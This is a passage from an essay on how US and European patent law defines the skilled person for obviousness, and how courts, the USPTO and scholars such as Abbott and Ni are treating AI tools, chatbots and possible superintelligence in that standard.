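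Commentators disagreed about how large the legal change was. Kwan called *Kubin* a major change that would make it easier to find biotechnology patents obvious. Holman had always favoured a narrow reading of *Deuel*, and *In re Kubin* (2009), on Holman's Biotech IP Blog, took *Kubin* to limit *Deuel* to its facts. Patently-O's *In re Kubin* (2009) stressed that an invention can still be obvious to try without being legally obvious.

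The court presented *Kubin* as a return to *O'Farrell*, its 1988 decision. *O'Farrell* described two situations in which something obvious to try is still not obvious. In one, a researcher would have to vary every parameter or try many possibilities with no sign of which might work. In the other, the prior art offers only general guidance about a promising new field.

Courts have gone back and forth on whether "obvious to try" counts against an inventor. Kwan traces decisions that used it this way in 1946 and 1958, criticism of the idea from 1963, cautious acceptance in 1988, and rejection in 1995, before *KSR* revived it in 2007. The 1995 rejection did not reflect any decline in researchers' resourcefulness. Anyone who writes a moving comparator into a superintelligence threshold should therefore expect that courts could also move it, in either direction, even if people and machines stay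 the same.

New prior art has since made the cloning question less important. Kwan notes that scientists have sequenced the complete human genome, and that a skilled person with a full database can search it for the DNA sequences that could encode a given protein. Deuel's team had to run a series of experiments to do work that can now start with a search.

### British standards and an American worker

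The skilled person's knowledge can also grow when a court decides that ordinary workers know more than courts had assumed. In *Sage Products v. Stewart*, a 2025 decision about sterilized products containing the antiseptic chlorhexidine, the Federal Circuit credited the skilled person with detailed knowledge of British regulatory standards, even though the innovator was American.

The patent scholar Dennis Crouch considers this part of a troubling trend in which courts increasingly credit the skilled person with knowledge and abilities that real workers don't have, so "ordinary skill" is no longer ordinary. He worries about fairness and predictability, since the more a court assumes the skilled person knows, the easier it is to argue that this person would have made the invention.

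The law already presumed that the skilled person had perfect knowledge, so the gap between that person and real workers is much older than *Sage*. Knowledge of British standards could be realistic if American companies in this field routinely work with them. The petroleum engineer in *McCoy* had access to experts because real petroleum engineers did. Crouch's objection is strongest where a court credits the skilled person with specialist knowledge without evidence that real workers in the field have it or can get it.

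### Judging a past date

The Supreme Court decided *KSR* more than nine years after Engelgau's invention. By then, everyone in the courtroom knew that putting the sensor on the pivot worked. In *Graham*, the Court had warned against the temptation to read an invention's lessons into the prior art. Experiments have measured this hindsight bias, and a judge cannot avoid it just by knowing which date applies.

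*Deuel* shows a related difficulty with evidence. In 1993, the patent office's board remarked that its examiners constantly advised it that cloning procedures "are routine". The board needed to know whether they had been routine by 1990. In a fast-moving field, a difficult experiment can become standard in three years, and people who use a technique every day may forget when it became easy. The examiner also asserted that scientists already knew proteins of this kind were very similar across species and tissues. The Federal Circuit noted that the examiner had cited no prior art showing that searching the placenta and uterus libraries would have been obvious.

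If a court required a dated document for every step of the skilled person's reasoning, it would reduce hindsight but also make the skilled person less capable than real workers, who seldom publish what they all consider obvious. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court made this point about fields in which market demand drives design more than scientific literature does. It therefore warned judges about hindsight but refused to let rigid rules keep them from using common sense.

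The best evidence of what a skilled person could do is often what the inventors wrote at the time. Kubin and Goodwin argued on appeal that the prior art gave too little guidance on preparing the cells for a DNA library. But they had written in their application that scientists could recover the DNA by "standard biochemical methods", and had cited the same edition of the cloning manual that the patent office used against them.

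## Does the skilled person already use AI tools?

The skilled person probably already uses AI tools in some fields, but no American court appears to have ruled directly on the question. The Federal Circuit came closest in 2025, in a case about heart monitors. The U.S. patent office asked for public comment on AI and the skilled person in 2024 and does not appear to have taken a position since. European appeal boards have held that a chatbot is not a skilled person, but those decisions don't settle whether a skilled person may use one.

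Engineers can build AI into a product or use it to design one. A watch might use machine learning to detect irregular heartbeats, for example. The designer of a watch with no AI in it might still have used a chatbot to find a clever place for a sensor. AI as a design tool matters more for obviousness, because it could help the skilled person with almost any invention.

### The heart-monitor case

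AliveCor owned three patents on detecting arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats, with a wearable device. The Federal Circuit's March 2025 opinion, published on FindLaw as *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, describes a smartwatch that uses light to track blood flow, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). A phone checks the resulting heart rate for irregularities. If it finds any, it prompts the user to take an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity.

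AliveCor accused Apple of infringing the patents, and Apple asked the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel them. The board found every claim obvious, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

Some of the claims added only machine learning to the basic method. One added the step of "determining a presence of said arrhythmia using a machine learning algorithm". No claim required a specific type of algorithm, and the patents' examples ranged from simple ranking and labelling to neural networks.

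Apple relied on three earlier documents:

- Shmueli's patent application described a wrist device with both kinds of sensor, which prompted the user to take an ECG when the light sensor picked up an irregularity.
- Yu Hen Hu and colleagues had used machine learning in 1997 to classify heartbeats from ECGs. They combined a model based on many patients with one based on the individual, and wrote that others could easily adapt the approach to other kinds of patient monitoring.
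- Qiao Li and Gari Clifford had used machine learning in 2012 to reduce false alarms in intensive care, combining up to 114 features of ECG, PPG and sometimes blood pressure data.

AliveCor wanted the court to confine each paper to the particular use of machine learning it described. The court refused, citing *KSR* for the point that the skilled person is not an automaton and can draw inferences. It saw nothing wrong with the board's view that this person would have thought of using machine learning with PPG data, even if neither paper described that precise use.

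Because AliveCor's claims covered machine learning of any kind, Apple only had to show that it was obvious to use machine learning "generally" on this sort of heart data. If AliveCor had claimed a particular neural network, Apple would have needed more specific evidence.

Because the claims were broad, the board also concluded that a skilled person did not need advanced expertise in computer science and machine learning. This resolved an argument about Apple's expert, Bernard Chaitman, who had extensive experience with tools for detecting heart conditions but none with specific, complex algorithms. The court found no error in the board's conclusion. The skilled person in *AliveCor* therefore knew that machine learning was useful for heart data but did not have to specialize in it.

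A judge at the U.S. International Trade Commission, which can block imports, had reached the opposite result on some of the same claims in 2022. The judge thought Apple's case for obviousness was "strong" but found that other evidence outweighed it, especially the unusual praise for AliveCor's product in a medical journal. AliveCor never asked the board to consider this evidence, so the Federal Circuit declined to consider the matter on appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Escapes Watch Ban as Court Nixes Heart-Monitor Patents* (2025) reported that the Federal Circuit's ruling kept the commission from enforcing a ban on certain Apple Watch imports.

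### How far the decision reaches

Ni reads *AliveCor* broadly, as an explicit endorsement of a skilled person who has access to machine learning algorithms. On this reading, a skilled person in the drug industry can arguably use any machine learning algorithm in the prior art, even one designed for another purpose, and might also modify existing algorithms and apply them to different types of data.

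The opinion supports only part of this. The court accepted that the skilled person could apply a known technique to a different kind of data. It did not discuss modifying algorithms, and the claims did not require it. In the opinion, "generally" describes how little Apple had to prove against such broad claims, but Ni reads it as describing what the skilled person can do.

The court also had no reason to ask whether the skilled person would have used AI to come up with the watch. The systems in the earlier papers sorted heartbeats and alarms but could not propose a design. AliveCor had filed its complaint against Apple by April 2021, so the skilled person in the case predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

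The opinion better fits the narrower reading in Fenwick's *Healthtech Patents* (2025), that AI alone won't earn a company a patent. The Federal Circuit reached a similar result on different grounds in *Recentive* (2025). According to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2025), the court held that merely applying generic machine learning to a new data environment can't be patented. That rule concerns what kinds of things qualify for a patent, so the court could apply it without referring to a skilled person.

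Ni has better support in *Kubin*, where the court considered reliable cloning techniques when deciding what researchers could have found. Those techniques were research tools, as a chatbot would be for an engineer. If an AI system becomes as reliable and familiar in some field as cloning was by then, *Kubin* gives a court good reason to let the skilled person use it.

### The U.S. patent office's questions

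USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the opinions on AI and the skilled person that the office had been collecting since 2019. Some commenters argued that AI systems could not affect the skilled person because they are not persons. Others expected ordinary AI systems to raise the level of skill once they became widely available, as earlier technologies had, while some cautioned that AI had not yet reached every field. In 2023, a few commenters proposed that whatever AI contributed to an invention should count as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant could show otherwise.

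The 2024 request contained 15 questions, six of them about the skilled person. The office asked whether the "person" has to be human and how to determine which AI tools are in common use. It asked whether access to AI makes more things common knowledge or obvious to try, and whether it brings more distant fields within the skilled person's reach. It also raised two technical problems. AI systems can give different answers to the same request, which complicates any judgment about whether the skilled person would have expected success. A model may also have learned from information newer than the filing date.

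The office stressed that its request was not guidance and its questions did not reflect any position. Kass (2024), in *AI Prior Art Is Either Nothing New Or A Red Flag*, reported that technology companies, drugmakers and industry groups were divided in their answers.

USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), which replaced a version from February 2024, covers who counts as the inventor when someone invents with the help of AI. Under the guidance, only a human can be an inventor, and AI systems are tools "analogous to laboratory equipment, computer software, research databases". It does not discuss obviousness, but if AI is like laboratory equipment, it is hard to see why courts should ignore it when they already take laboratory techniques into account. The comparison doesn't show that every worker has AI tools, since some laboratory equipment is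 rare.

The guidance does rely on ordinary skill in one place, its definition of conception. A person becomes an inventor by conceiving the invention, which means having an idea so definite that anyone with ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research. A skilled person with better AI could do more of the remaining work. Better tools might therefore let people qualify as inventors with less complete ideas, but also make those ideas more likely to be obvious.

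IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) points out that the office's guidance binds patent examiners but not the trial courts, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board or the Federal Circuit. The article also describes a pilot program, launched in October 2025, in which the office sends applicants an AI-generated list of prior art before examination. A better search tool helps the office find documents it can use against an application, but it doesn't add to what the skilled person knows, because the law already presumes that this person knows all the relevant prior art.

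### European boards and chatbots

In Europe, parties have tried to use a chatbot as a stand-in for the skilled person. Rieter, a textile machinery maker, held a patent on a method for safely starting and stopping the rotor of a spinning machine, which its competitor Saurer challenged before the EPO. Rieter argued that the prior art did not disclose certain features of its claim, properly read. Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person* explains that Rieter supported this argument with ChatGPT's answers to questions about what the terms meant.

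The appeal board rejected this evidence and revoked the patent in 2025. IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* (2025) reports two of the board's reasons: the model's training data was unknown, and its answers depended on the context and the exact wording of the question. GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* discusses this decision and T 0206/22, in which a party also relied on ChatGPT. The boards observed that the skilled person is a specialist in a well-defined field, which a chatbot is not, and that a chatbot may draw on information from after the relevant date.

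Critics have questioned the reasoning. Kangxin's *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art* calls the objection about unknown training data the weakest, because large models are trained on so many books, websites and public documents that they have probably learned the common knowledge of most technical fields.

The objection about dates is the most serious one for patent law. The training data of a 2025 model may include ten years of papers that a skilled person in 2015 could not have seen, and even the disputed patent. Asking such a model whether the invention was obvious invites hindsight bias, and prompting it to answer as if it were 2015 will not reliably remove the influence of the later material.

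These decisions leave room for a skilled person who uses a chatbot, because the boards only had to decide whether ChatGPT's answers showed how a specialist would understand the words in a claim. A court can accept that specialists use chatbots without treating a chatbot as a specialist. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, an article in the journal of the European patent attorneys' institute, sets out scenarios for how generative AI might affect the European test, from no impact to transformative change.

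Another board said in T 0528/25, quoted in Just Patent Law (2026), that an invention developed using AI can still involve an inventive step if it would not have been obvious to the skilled person in view of the prior art. This conflicts with the 2023 proposal to treat AI's contributions as automatically obvious. The board's statement doesn't specify whether the skilled person also has AI. If the inventor had AI and the skilled person did not, AI-assisted inventions would be easier to patent.

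### Is it ordinary to use AI?

According to Ni, the drug company Amgen held that a person with access to AI has extraordinary skill. Part of the concern is that humans cannot learn from data as AI does. The obvious reply is that people in the past would have found many of today's ordinary tools extraordinary. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from the technology trade group CCIA, compares today's engineers with those of the 18th century. Today's engineers are no more intelligent, but they have more education and use computers instead of slide rules, so the level of ordinary skill is higher. CCIA believes that AI has already raised it further in some fields.

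Amgen's argument is weak when applied to tools in general, because a tool that everyone in a field uses doesn't give anyone extraordinary skill relative to their colleagues. It is stronger when applied to creativity. Courts have always assumed that the skilled person lacks whatever sets inventors apart, and if an AI system can supply it, a skilled person with that system is no longer a plodder. In its *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Intellectual Property Owners Association tries to preserve this limit by insisting that obviousness must be judged by the skilled person's human mind, but it also accepts that this person may use AI models as tools. It doesn't explain how a court should treat an idea that no ordinary engineer would have had alone but that many would have recognised as good once a model suggested it.

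The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), a drug industry group, made a more factual argument. Ni reports that it told the patent office in July 2024 that AI use in drug development was recent and still highly experimental, and that companies used different models in different areas of technology. A chemist might need one model to generate molecules and another to improve them, so a court could not simply assume that the skilled person had "AI".

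This is a good reason to go field by field, which CCIA also favours, but not to keep AI out of the analysis permanently. PhRMA was describing the industry in 2024, and its description may be right for a patent filed that year but wrong for one filed in 2026. Drug companies also depend on patents to recover the cost of clinical trials, so they benefit if the skilled person finds few molecules obvious.

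John Villasenor, a scholar whose 2024 article Ni discusses, thinks it would be misguided to adjust the skilled person to match the most advanced AI tools, because they are often prohibitively expensive and only a small subset of inventors can get them. Ni answers with *Pfizer v. Apotex*, a 2007 Federal Circuit decision in which the court held that a technique can be routine even if it takes "extensive time, money, and effort to carry out".

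The *Pfizer* case only partly answers the objection. It shows that an expensive technique can be routine, as when every large company in an industry pays for the same slow series of tests, but not that a tool is routine when most of the industry cannot get it at any reasonable price. Villasenor's argument is therefore persuasive for a specialised model that only a few laboratories can afford, but weak for a general-purpose chatbot that costs less each month than a textbook.

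Ni also makes a policy argument for crediting the skilled person with AI. A company with a patent on a drug can use AI to search for similar molecules that are likely to work, then claim them in follow-on patents to keep cheaper competitors out. If the skilled person had no AI, these minor variations might look inventive. But many of these follow-on patents are "continuations", which keep the filing date of the original application, so a court would give the skilled person only the tools of that earlier date. Crediting the skilled person with AI would therefore stop continuations only if AI was already an ordinary tool when the company first applied.

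Another dispute is whether the skilled person could expect success from an AI system that answers differently each time. This matters because an invention is more likely to be obvious if the skilled person would have expected it to succeed. CCIA compares such a system to a die, whose next roll is unpredictable but always between one and six. Similarly, a model might give a different design each time, but nearly always one that works. The expectation of success depends on how likely the output is to work, so a model that often makes things up would do little to make an invention obvious. A model that produces far more suggestions than anyone could try might not help much either.

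### Which tools count, and from what date?

The Intellectual Property Owners Association proposes the most usable rule, which is that an AI tool could affect the level of ordinary skill if people in the relevant field had access to it and used it frequently when the applicant filed. The association suggests proving this much as one proves that a document was publicly accessible. That method would prove access but not use. A library record can show that engineers could have read a thesis, and a release date can show that they could have used a model, but neither shows that they did. CCIA points to existing programs in which examiners visit companies to learn about the technology they use, which would give the patent office better evidence.

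The association would also require a patent office that relies on a particular model's output to show that the model was available before the filing date, and that its training data and any information it used to produce the answer also dated from before then. This requirement would deal with the hindsight problem that the European boards noticed, but few examiners could meet it, since developers rarely publish a full list of their models' training data.

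CCIA would mostly avoid the problem. It advises the office to consider the trend towards higher skill and generally not to rely on the output of specific AI systems. This is easier to administer but gives an examiner less guidance. An examiner could infer from the trend that engineers in 2026 are more capable than those in 2020, but not whether they would have thought of a particular pedal or molecule.

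The two groups disagree most clearly about prior art from other fields. In *GPAC*, the asbestos case, the court let the skilled person draw on patents for tent flaps because they addressed a problem that the inventor faced. AI systems are good at finding such connections, so CCIA expects them to widen the range of fields that a skilled person would consult, if someone can explain why AI would link those fields. A model for designing semiconductors may well include information about metals, but is less likely to include information about making paint. The Intellectual Property Owners Association replies that searching a field faster doesn't give anyone a reason to search it, so documents unrelated to the problem remain irrelevant.

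The association is right about documents with no bearing on the problem. But engineers who describe a problem to a chatbot don't have to choose a field first, and the answer may mention tent flaps even if nobody asked about tents. If engineers in some field routinely work this way, they no longer take the step a court has in mind when it asks which fields they would have thought of searching.

### Secret models and data

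A real researcher may have better AI than the law gives the skilled person, because a company's confidential documents and databases are not prior art. Ni points out that drug companies usually keep both their models and their training data secret. Researchers in the industry have complained that the public datasets for a given task are usually smaller than those large companies hold privately. Small changes in a model's settings or training data can also greatly change its performance, so a published description may reveal little about what the company's own version can do.

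Suppose ten large drug companies each train the same published type of model on their own secret test results, and any of the ten models would pick out a certain molecule that the same type of model trained on public data would miss. Each company could find the molecule with a routine computer run, but the first to apply may well get a patent, because the molecule would surprise a skilled person who has only the public data.

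Ni concludes that AI could distort the standard in either direction. The skilled person knows every published algorithm, which no real chemist does, so more inventions are obvious. But the skilled person lacks the private data that real chemists use, which makes fewer inventions obvious. The net effect probably depends on the field. The skilled person may be stronger than most real workers where the best tools are on public sale, but much weaker where private data matters most, as in much of drug discovery.

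A court could try to narrow the gap by treating secret tools as part of the level of ordinary skill instead of as prior art. In *McCoy*, the Federal Circuit gave the skilled petroleum engineer access to experts because real ones routinely had it, and a witness could similarly testify that every large drug company has an in-house model. But the court would still not know what suggestions a typical in-house model would have produced before the filing date, because the companies would be reluctant to reveal their models and the same model can produce different answers on different days. Patents are not much help either, since research by Arti Rai, cited by Ni, found that only a fairly small number of those held by AI-focused drug companies mentioned using AI.

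It is also debatable whether the ten companies' molecule should get a patent. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court wanted to reserve patents for inventions that nobody would devise or disclose without the prospect of one, and each of the ten companies would have found this molecule anyway. But finding a molecule is only the first step in making a medicine, and Ni warns that companies would probably abandon clinical trials if they could not get patents.

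A superintelligence threshold could have the same gap. If a law compared a new system with engineers who use publicly available AI, it would leave out what engineers inside AI companies can do with unreleased models. Regulators could require those companies to disclose their internal tools, which a court in an ordinary patent case has less power to do. But regulators would still have to decide whether a tool that only one company has should raise the comparator for everybody.

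### A hypothetical case from theoretical computer science

Suppose that most researchers in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of algorithms and the limits of computation, regularly use a chatbot that anyone can buy. Its developer releases a new version in November. Later that month, three specialists apply for a patent on an algorithm that researchers had sought for decades. They say that the new version came up with the main ideas and that they only checked and simplified the result. Whether pure mathematics can be patented is a separate question.

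Under the Intellectual Property Owners Association's proposed rule, the skilled person has the new version if it was accessible and people in the field used it frequently at the filing date. Access is easy to show because the model was on sale, but frequent use is harder to prove. A prominent researcher might testify that working with AI had become standard, but a court would want more than one person's impression. The new version had also been out for only a few weeks, so the court would have to decide whether frequent use of earlier versions counts.

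If it does, a skilled theorist would have the new version at the end of November but not in October, though the earlier version might have been nearly as good. When models improve quickly, a month's difference in filing date could matter.

The harder problem is what the skilled theorist would have done with the model. Courts usually treat other people's failures as a sign that an invention was not obvious, but the people who had failed to find this algorithm didn't have the new version. A court would have to decide how a researcher of ordinary skill would have put the problem to the model, how many times they would have tried, and whether they would have recognised a correct answer among the wrong ones. The three applicants did recognise it, but they are specialists, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary researcher would have.

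## How could the standard be rewritten for AI, and would everything become obvious?

If a chatbot can supply the main ideas of an invention, many inventions may become obvious once courts assume that the skilled person has one. Scholars disagree about whether courts can handle this under the existing test, should redefine the skilled person, or need a different test altogether. Many of them are responding to the law professor Ryan Abbott, who argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that machines will replace the skilled person in one field after another, and that if they keep improving, nothing anyone invents may qualify for a patent.

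Abbott makes a good case that the standard should rise. But everything would become obvious only if the machines in ordinary use could match the best ones, and Abbott doesn't show that they could.

### From a person to a machine

Abbott's first, modest change would have courts add "technologies used by active workers" to the factors they consider when they set the level of ordinary skill, so the skilled chemist would have whatever software real chemists use. The second change would make an "inventive machine" the skilled person once using one becomes the standard way to do research in a field or on a particular problem. A machine is inventive if its contribution would make a human an inventor if a human had made it.

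The article divides this history into five phases, with timings as Abbott saw them in 2019:

| Phase | Who invents | Skilled person | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | A person | Past |
| 2 | Mostly people, with some competition from specialised AI | A person using AI | Present |
| 3 | People and specialised AI, on about equal terms | A person using AI or, in some fields, a specialised AI | Short term |
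| 4 | Mostly specialised and general AI | A general AI that can use specialised AI | Medium term |
| 5 | Superintelligent AI | A superintelligent AI | Long term |

General AI here means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Abbott cited surveys of experts and estimated that it was perhaps 25 years away.

Two closely related kinds of research could have different skilled persons on the same date. Abbott thought machines might soon become the main way to find new uses for existing drugs, while people still did most of the work of finding new drug targets, the molecules in the body that a drug acts on.

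Abbott uses a dispute between Mobil and Amoco over oil-refining catalysts to show how the phases would work in court. Mobil's expert said the skilled person had a bachelor's degree and two to three years of experience, Amoco's expert said a doctorate and several years, and the trial court settled on a master's degree and two or three years. Abbott imagines the same case at three dates. In 2019, the skilled chemist has a system like IBM's Watson, which holds data on every known catalyst and can test variations on a design. A new catalyst might then be obvious if it was a minor variation on one from ammonia production and the computer could do all the work of checking it. Ten years later, chemists normally give a computer the data and the requirements and ask it for a new catalyst, so the court considers what would have been obvious to the machine. Fifteen years after that, the patent office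 might ask a general AI whether a new catalyst is obvious.

Someone would have to choose which machine sets the standard. Suppose one system has 35% of the market for catalyst research and another has 20%. If the leading system alone set the standard, its own inventions would be the most likely to look obvious, which would penalise its users for its popularity. Abbott would instead refuse a patent only if the invention would be obvious to both systems, so that people with a machine that outperforms its competitors can still get patents.

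Abbott would also let the skilled machine draw on prior art from every field. Courts exclude unrelated fields because no real inventor could read everything, and that reason doesn't apply if a machine can.

This seems to contradict the old rule that the skilled person lacks whatever sets inventors apart. Abbott replies that inventiveness is relative, so a kind of result becomes ordinary once machines routinely produce it. If courts kept the old standard, ordinary workers could patent their routine output, and companies would have to search through and license far more patents before they could make anything.

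### Would a superintelligent machine end patents?

Abbott writes of the last phase, "Everything will be obvious to a sufficiently intelligent machine." The article follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in describing superintelligence as the result of a general AI improving itself repeatedly until it surpasses human intelligence. It gives no test for when a system has reached that point and does not suggest basing one on the skilled person. A superintelligence threshold would use a human comparator to decide what counts as superintelligence, while Abbott uses superintelligence to predict what the skilled person will become.

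The prediction that everything would become obvious assumes that superintelligent systems are in ordinary use, because under Abbott's own rule a machine becomes the skilled person only when its use is standard in the field. Suppose one company builds such a system and keeps it in-house. Researchers elsewhere still use weaker systems, so the skilled person does too, and the company's inventions may not be obvious to that person. They would all become obvious only if ordinary researchers had a machine that could find whatever the company's machine could.

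Abbott accepts that for some time people could still get patents through an unusual insight, a better machine or data that nobody else has, but expects private data to matter less as machines learn to do more with less data. Ni doubts this for medicines, which need many kinds of data from several stages of development. Even a very intelligent machine might be unable to work out from published papers how a molecule behaved in a toxicity test that only one company had run.

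Because each patent is judged as of its own filing date, better machines would also stop new patents without cancelling old ones.

Abbott doesn't think the end of patents would be a disaster. If machines routinely produce inventions, few inventions need the incentive the Supreme Court had in mind in *Graham*. Medicines are the hard case because most of the cost comes after the invention. Abbott cites the industry's claim that a new drug costs about $2.2 billion and takes eight years on average, largely because of clinical trials. But governments can reward that work in other ways, such as with prizes, grants, tax incentives or a period in which nobody else may sell a copy. In the United States, new biologics (medicines derived from living things) already get 12 years of this protection.

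### Leaving the test to adapt

Some scholars think courts need no new standard. Ni discusses Connor Romm (2021), who would treat the tools available to a skilled person as prior art and assume that this person has "the good sense to use" them. Maurice Schellekens (2022) similarly expects the bar to rise automatically as better AI enters the normal toolkit. A judge would hear evidence about which tools people in the field used at the filing date, then decide what someone with those tools would have found obvious.

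Ni mainly objects that neither scholar explains how to work out what a person with an AI model can do. Courts had no formula for cloning either, but in *Kubin* a standard manual and the inventors' own description of the work as routine were good evidence. That approach should also work for an AI tool with a specific task, such as predicting how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. It works less well for a model that proposes ideas, because no manual lists the ideas it would have proposed.

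Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Regina Jin (2021) would assume that the skilled person's AI is an uncreative model from the prior art. This keeps the bar for patentability from rising too far, but it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary creativity that *KSR* gave the skilled person. It could also set the bar too low, since real researchers use models that make creative suggestions.

To supply the missing evidence, Kenny Truong (2024) proposes requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI. According to Ni, Truong thinks the patent office can already demand this under its power to request information relevant to patentability. An examiner could then compare a new application with what others in the field had reported. Abbott proposes a narrower duty, under which applicants would disclose only when a machine did the work of an inventor, and the office would total the disclosures for each class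 of technology.

The patent office's director said in May 2024 that the office was not introducing any new duty to disclose AI use. Ni adds that information material to patentability becomes public when the office grants the patent, so companies would fear that such a duty would expose their trade secrets. Even an examiner with access to every model might not be able to tell what an ordinary researcher would have done with them.

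The disclosures would also describe the wrong people, because everyone who applies for a patent claims to be an inventor, and Abbott himself warns in his article against inferring the skilled person's traits from those of inventors. Many applicants would probably understate the machine's part, since only a human can be an inventor and reporting that a machine had conceived the invention would give the patent office a reason to refuse the patent.

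### A team, an AI user or the best model

Traficonte and Armstrong would replace the skilled person with a team. The court would look up how many inventors are typical for the invention's type of technology and which fields they usually come from, then consider what such a team would have found obvious. The patent in the ear-drop case, *Daiichi*, belongs to a class where the median number of inventors is three. In 2020, 60% of patents in that class also belonged to at least one other class, most often organic chemistry. The ear-drop team would therefore have three members and might include a chemist. Several expert witnesses could discuss the invention with one another, as a real team would.

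A team standard could have changed the result of *Circuit Check v. QXQ* (2015), a case about equipment for testing circuit boards. The challenger relied on rock carving, engraved signs and a common machining technique. The Federal Circuit accepted that a skilled person might know of these techniques but found that this person would not have considered them for this problem. Traficonte and Armstrong think that a team with a machinist or engraver might have considered them. Even a team of electronics specialists might have thought of one of the techniques while brainstorming.

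They discuss AI only briefly. An AI helper might count as one more team member, or a lone inventor with AI might count as a team. If AI became capable enough, courts might need a "THOSITA-plus" standard (THOSITA stands for "team having ordinary skills in the arts"). Ni objects that courts can already treat one skilled person as knowing several fields, and that it is hard to measure how well a team communicates.

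The method has another weakness once AI does much of the work, because it counts the inventors named on patents, all of whom are human. If AI lets one chemist do the work of three, patents will name fewer people, and the law's hypothetical team will shrink just as real researchers become more capable.

Reinbold, in *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), keeps a single person but makes the relevant skill the use of AI. The design comes from *Altana Pharma v. Teva* (2009), a Federal Circuit case about when a new chemical compound is obvious. The court considered whether a chemist would have chosen a particular known compound as a starting point, had a reason to alter it, and reasonably expected to succeed. Reinbold puts an algorithm and its data in place of the starting compound. A court would decide:

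- whether an ordinary user of AI would have started with the same algorithm and data
- whether the prior art and the data would have given that user a reason to alter the algorithm to get the invention
- whether the user would reasonably have expected to succeed.

An applicant who carefully selected unusual data would have a better chance than one who ran a standard model on standard data. As Ni objects, this rewards human effort, although section 103 makes the manner of invention irrelevant. Ni adds that applicants would have to reveal details of their models, which drug companies' contracts with AI suppliers usually forbid. Reinbold also limits this standard to inventions that people make with AI's help. If the AI did the inventing, the court would have to set the level of skill from the AI's perspective, which leads back to Abbott's proposal.

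Gurgula, another scholar whom Ni discusses, would give the skilled person the best AI available at the time. The idea comes from a 1989 English judgment on a Genentech patent, which credited a hypothetical team with "the best available equipment". Courts would no longer have to work out which model was average. But American law requires ordinary skill, and the best equipment may be far from ordinary. Ni also points out that a judge may struggle to identify the best model of several years ago, especially if there have been breakthroughs since, and that the owner of the best model would be at a disadvantage because the model's results would look obvious. It is also unclear whether a model counts as "available" if its developer sells it to only a few customers.

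### One molecule, three answers

Suppose a company applies in March 2026 for a patent on a molecule that blocks an enzyme in a parasite. Chemists already know a related molecule that blocks the enzyme weakly. Most laboratories in the field use the same inexpensive model to generate and rank variations on a known molecule, and a laboratory can make and test about 50 of them in a routine round. With the usual public data, this model ranks the company's molecule 900th. A much better model, which is on sale but which few laboratories can afford, ranks it third. The company retrained the inexpensive model on public data from pesticide research, which nobody in the field had thought relevant, and the retrained model ranked the molecule tenth.

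If courts let the test adapt by itself, the skilled chemist has the inexpensive model and tests its top 50 suggestions. The company's molecule isn't among them, so it isn't obvious unless a challenger shows that an ordinary chemist would have thought of the pesticide data.

Under Gurgula's design, the skilled chemist has the expensive model and finds the molecule on the third try, so it is obvious.

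Even if the molecule, the prior art and the date are the same, Reinbold's answer depends on who applied. An ordinary user would have chosen the company's model but not its data, so the company probably gets its patent. If a rival had found the molecule by running the expensive model on the usual data, a court would examine the rival's choices instead. It might well decide that a competent user of AI would have made them, and refuse the patent.

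A legislature could have the same trouble with a superintelligence threshold, because the comparator "a professional using AI" may differ depending on whether the professional has the common model or the best one.

### Can people still do something that machines cannot?

Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, asks which inventions would still be non-obvious if a computer replaced the skilled person. Perritt contrasts Thomas Edison, who experimented methodically, with Nikola Tesla, who had sudden flashes of insight. Perritt argues that AI can do what Edison did, because it can predict results and experiment endlessly, but that it cannot have flashes of insight that go beyond the patterns in its training data. On this view, inventions that come from such flashes will remain non-obvious, so Perritt advises patent lawyers to find the part of an invention that came from a flash and write the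 claims around it.

This looks like a return to the "flash of creative genius" test that Congress rejected in 1952. Perritt can reply that a flash is only a sign that nobody could have predicted the result, and the article does stress unpredictability. But then the court has to decide whether an ordinary AI system could have reached the same invention by any route, and an idea that came to its inventor suddenly may be one that a model would list within seconds.

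Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, opposes a machine standard on principle. Kahwaji thinks the bargain between inventors and the public should serve human needs and not treat more technology as progress in itself. On this view, replacing the skilled person with a machine is neither proportionate nor appropriate. Kahwaji accepts that AI affects the prior art and what the skilled person knows, and isn't asking for an easier test. A strict test that allowed patents only for significant inventions might serve the public better.

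Kahwaji's argument concerns the purpose of patents and does not refute Abbott's prediction that a person with an inventive machine would find the same things obvious as the machine would alone. If the prediction is right, keeping a human in the definition makes no difference by itself. A human-centred test would also need to limit the person's tools, or how far the person may rely on them. Lawmakers could add such a limit, but they would have to justify it by their purpose, since the test would no longer describe how people work.

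### Replacing the comparison

After rejecting all of these designs, Ni proposes a new test for drug molecules called "inventive commercial viability". A company would tell the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its AI model, training data and training process in return for faster review. The FDA would assess the molecule's safety and efficacy and compare it with similar compounds in its records. It would still have 30 days to review the company's application to start human trials, and it would share selected findings with the patent office. The patent office would then decide whether the molecule was both inventive and commercially viable.

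Ni chose the FDA partly because companies already tell it far more than they tell the patent office. Companies need the FDA's permission to run trials, and the FDA must keep their trade secrets confidential. The patent office generally has to publish what it relies on, which could expose those secrets. Ni replies that the FDA can share confidential information with other agencies under written agreements, and that Congress could create an exemption from publication if necessary.

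The word "inventive" brings back the old problem, because a comparison with similar compounds can show that a molecule is better but not that it was hard to find. If being better is enough, Ni's test resembles the one in Justice Woodbury's doorknob dissent. Such a test might suit medicines, since the expensive part is proving that they work, but it would reward useful products instead of difficult ideas.

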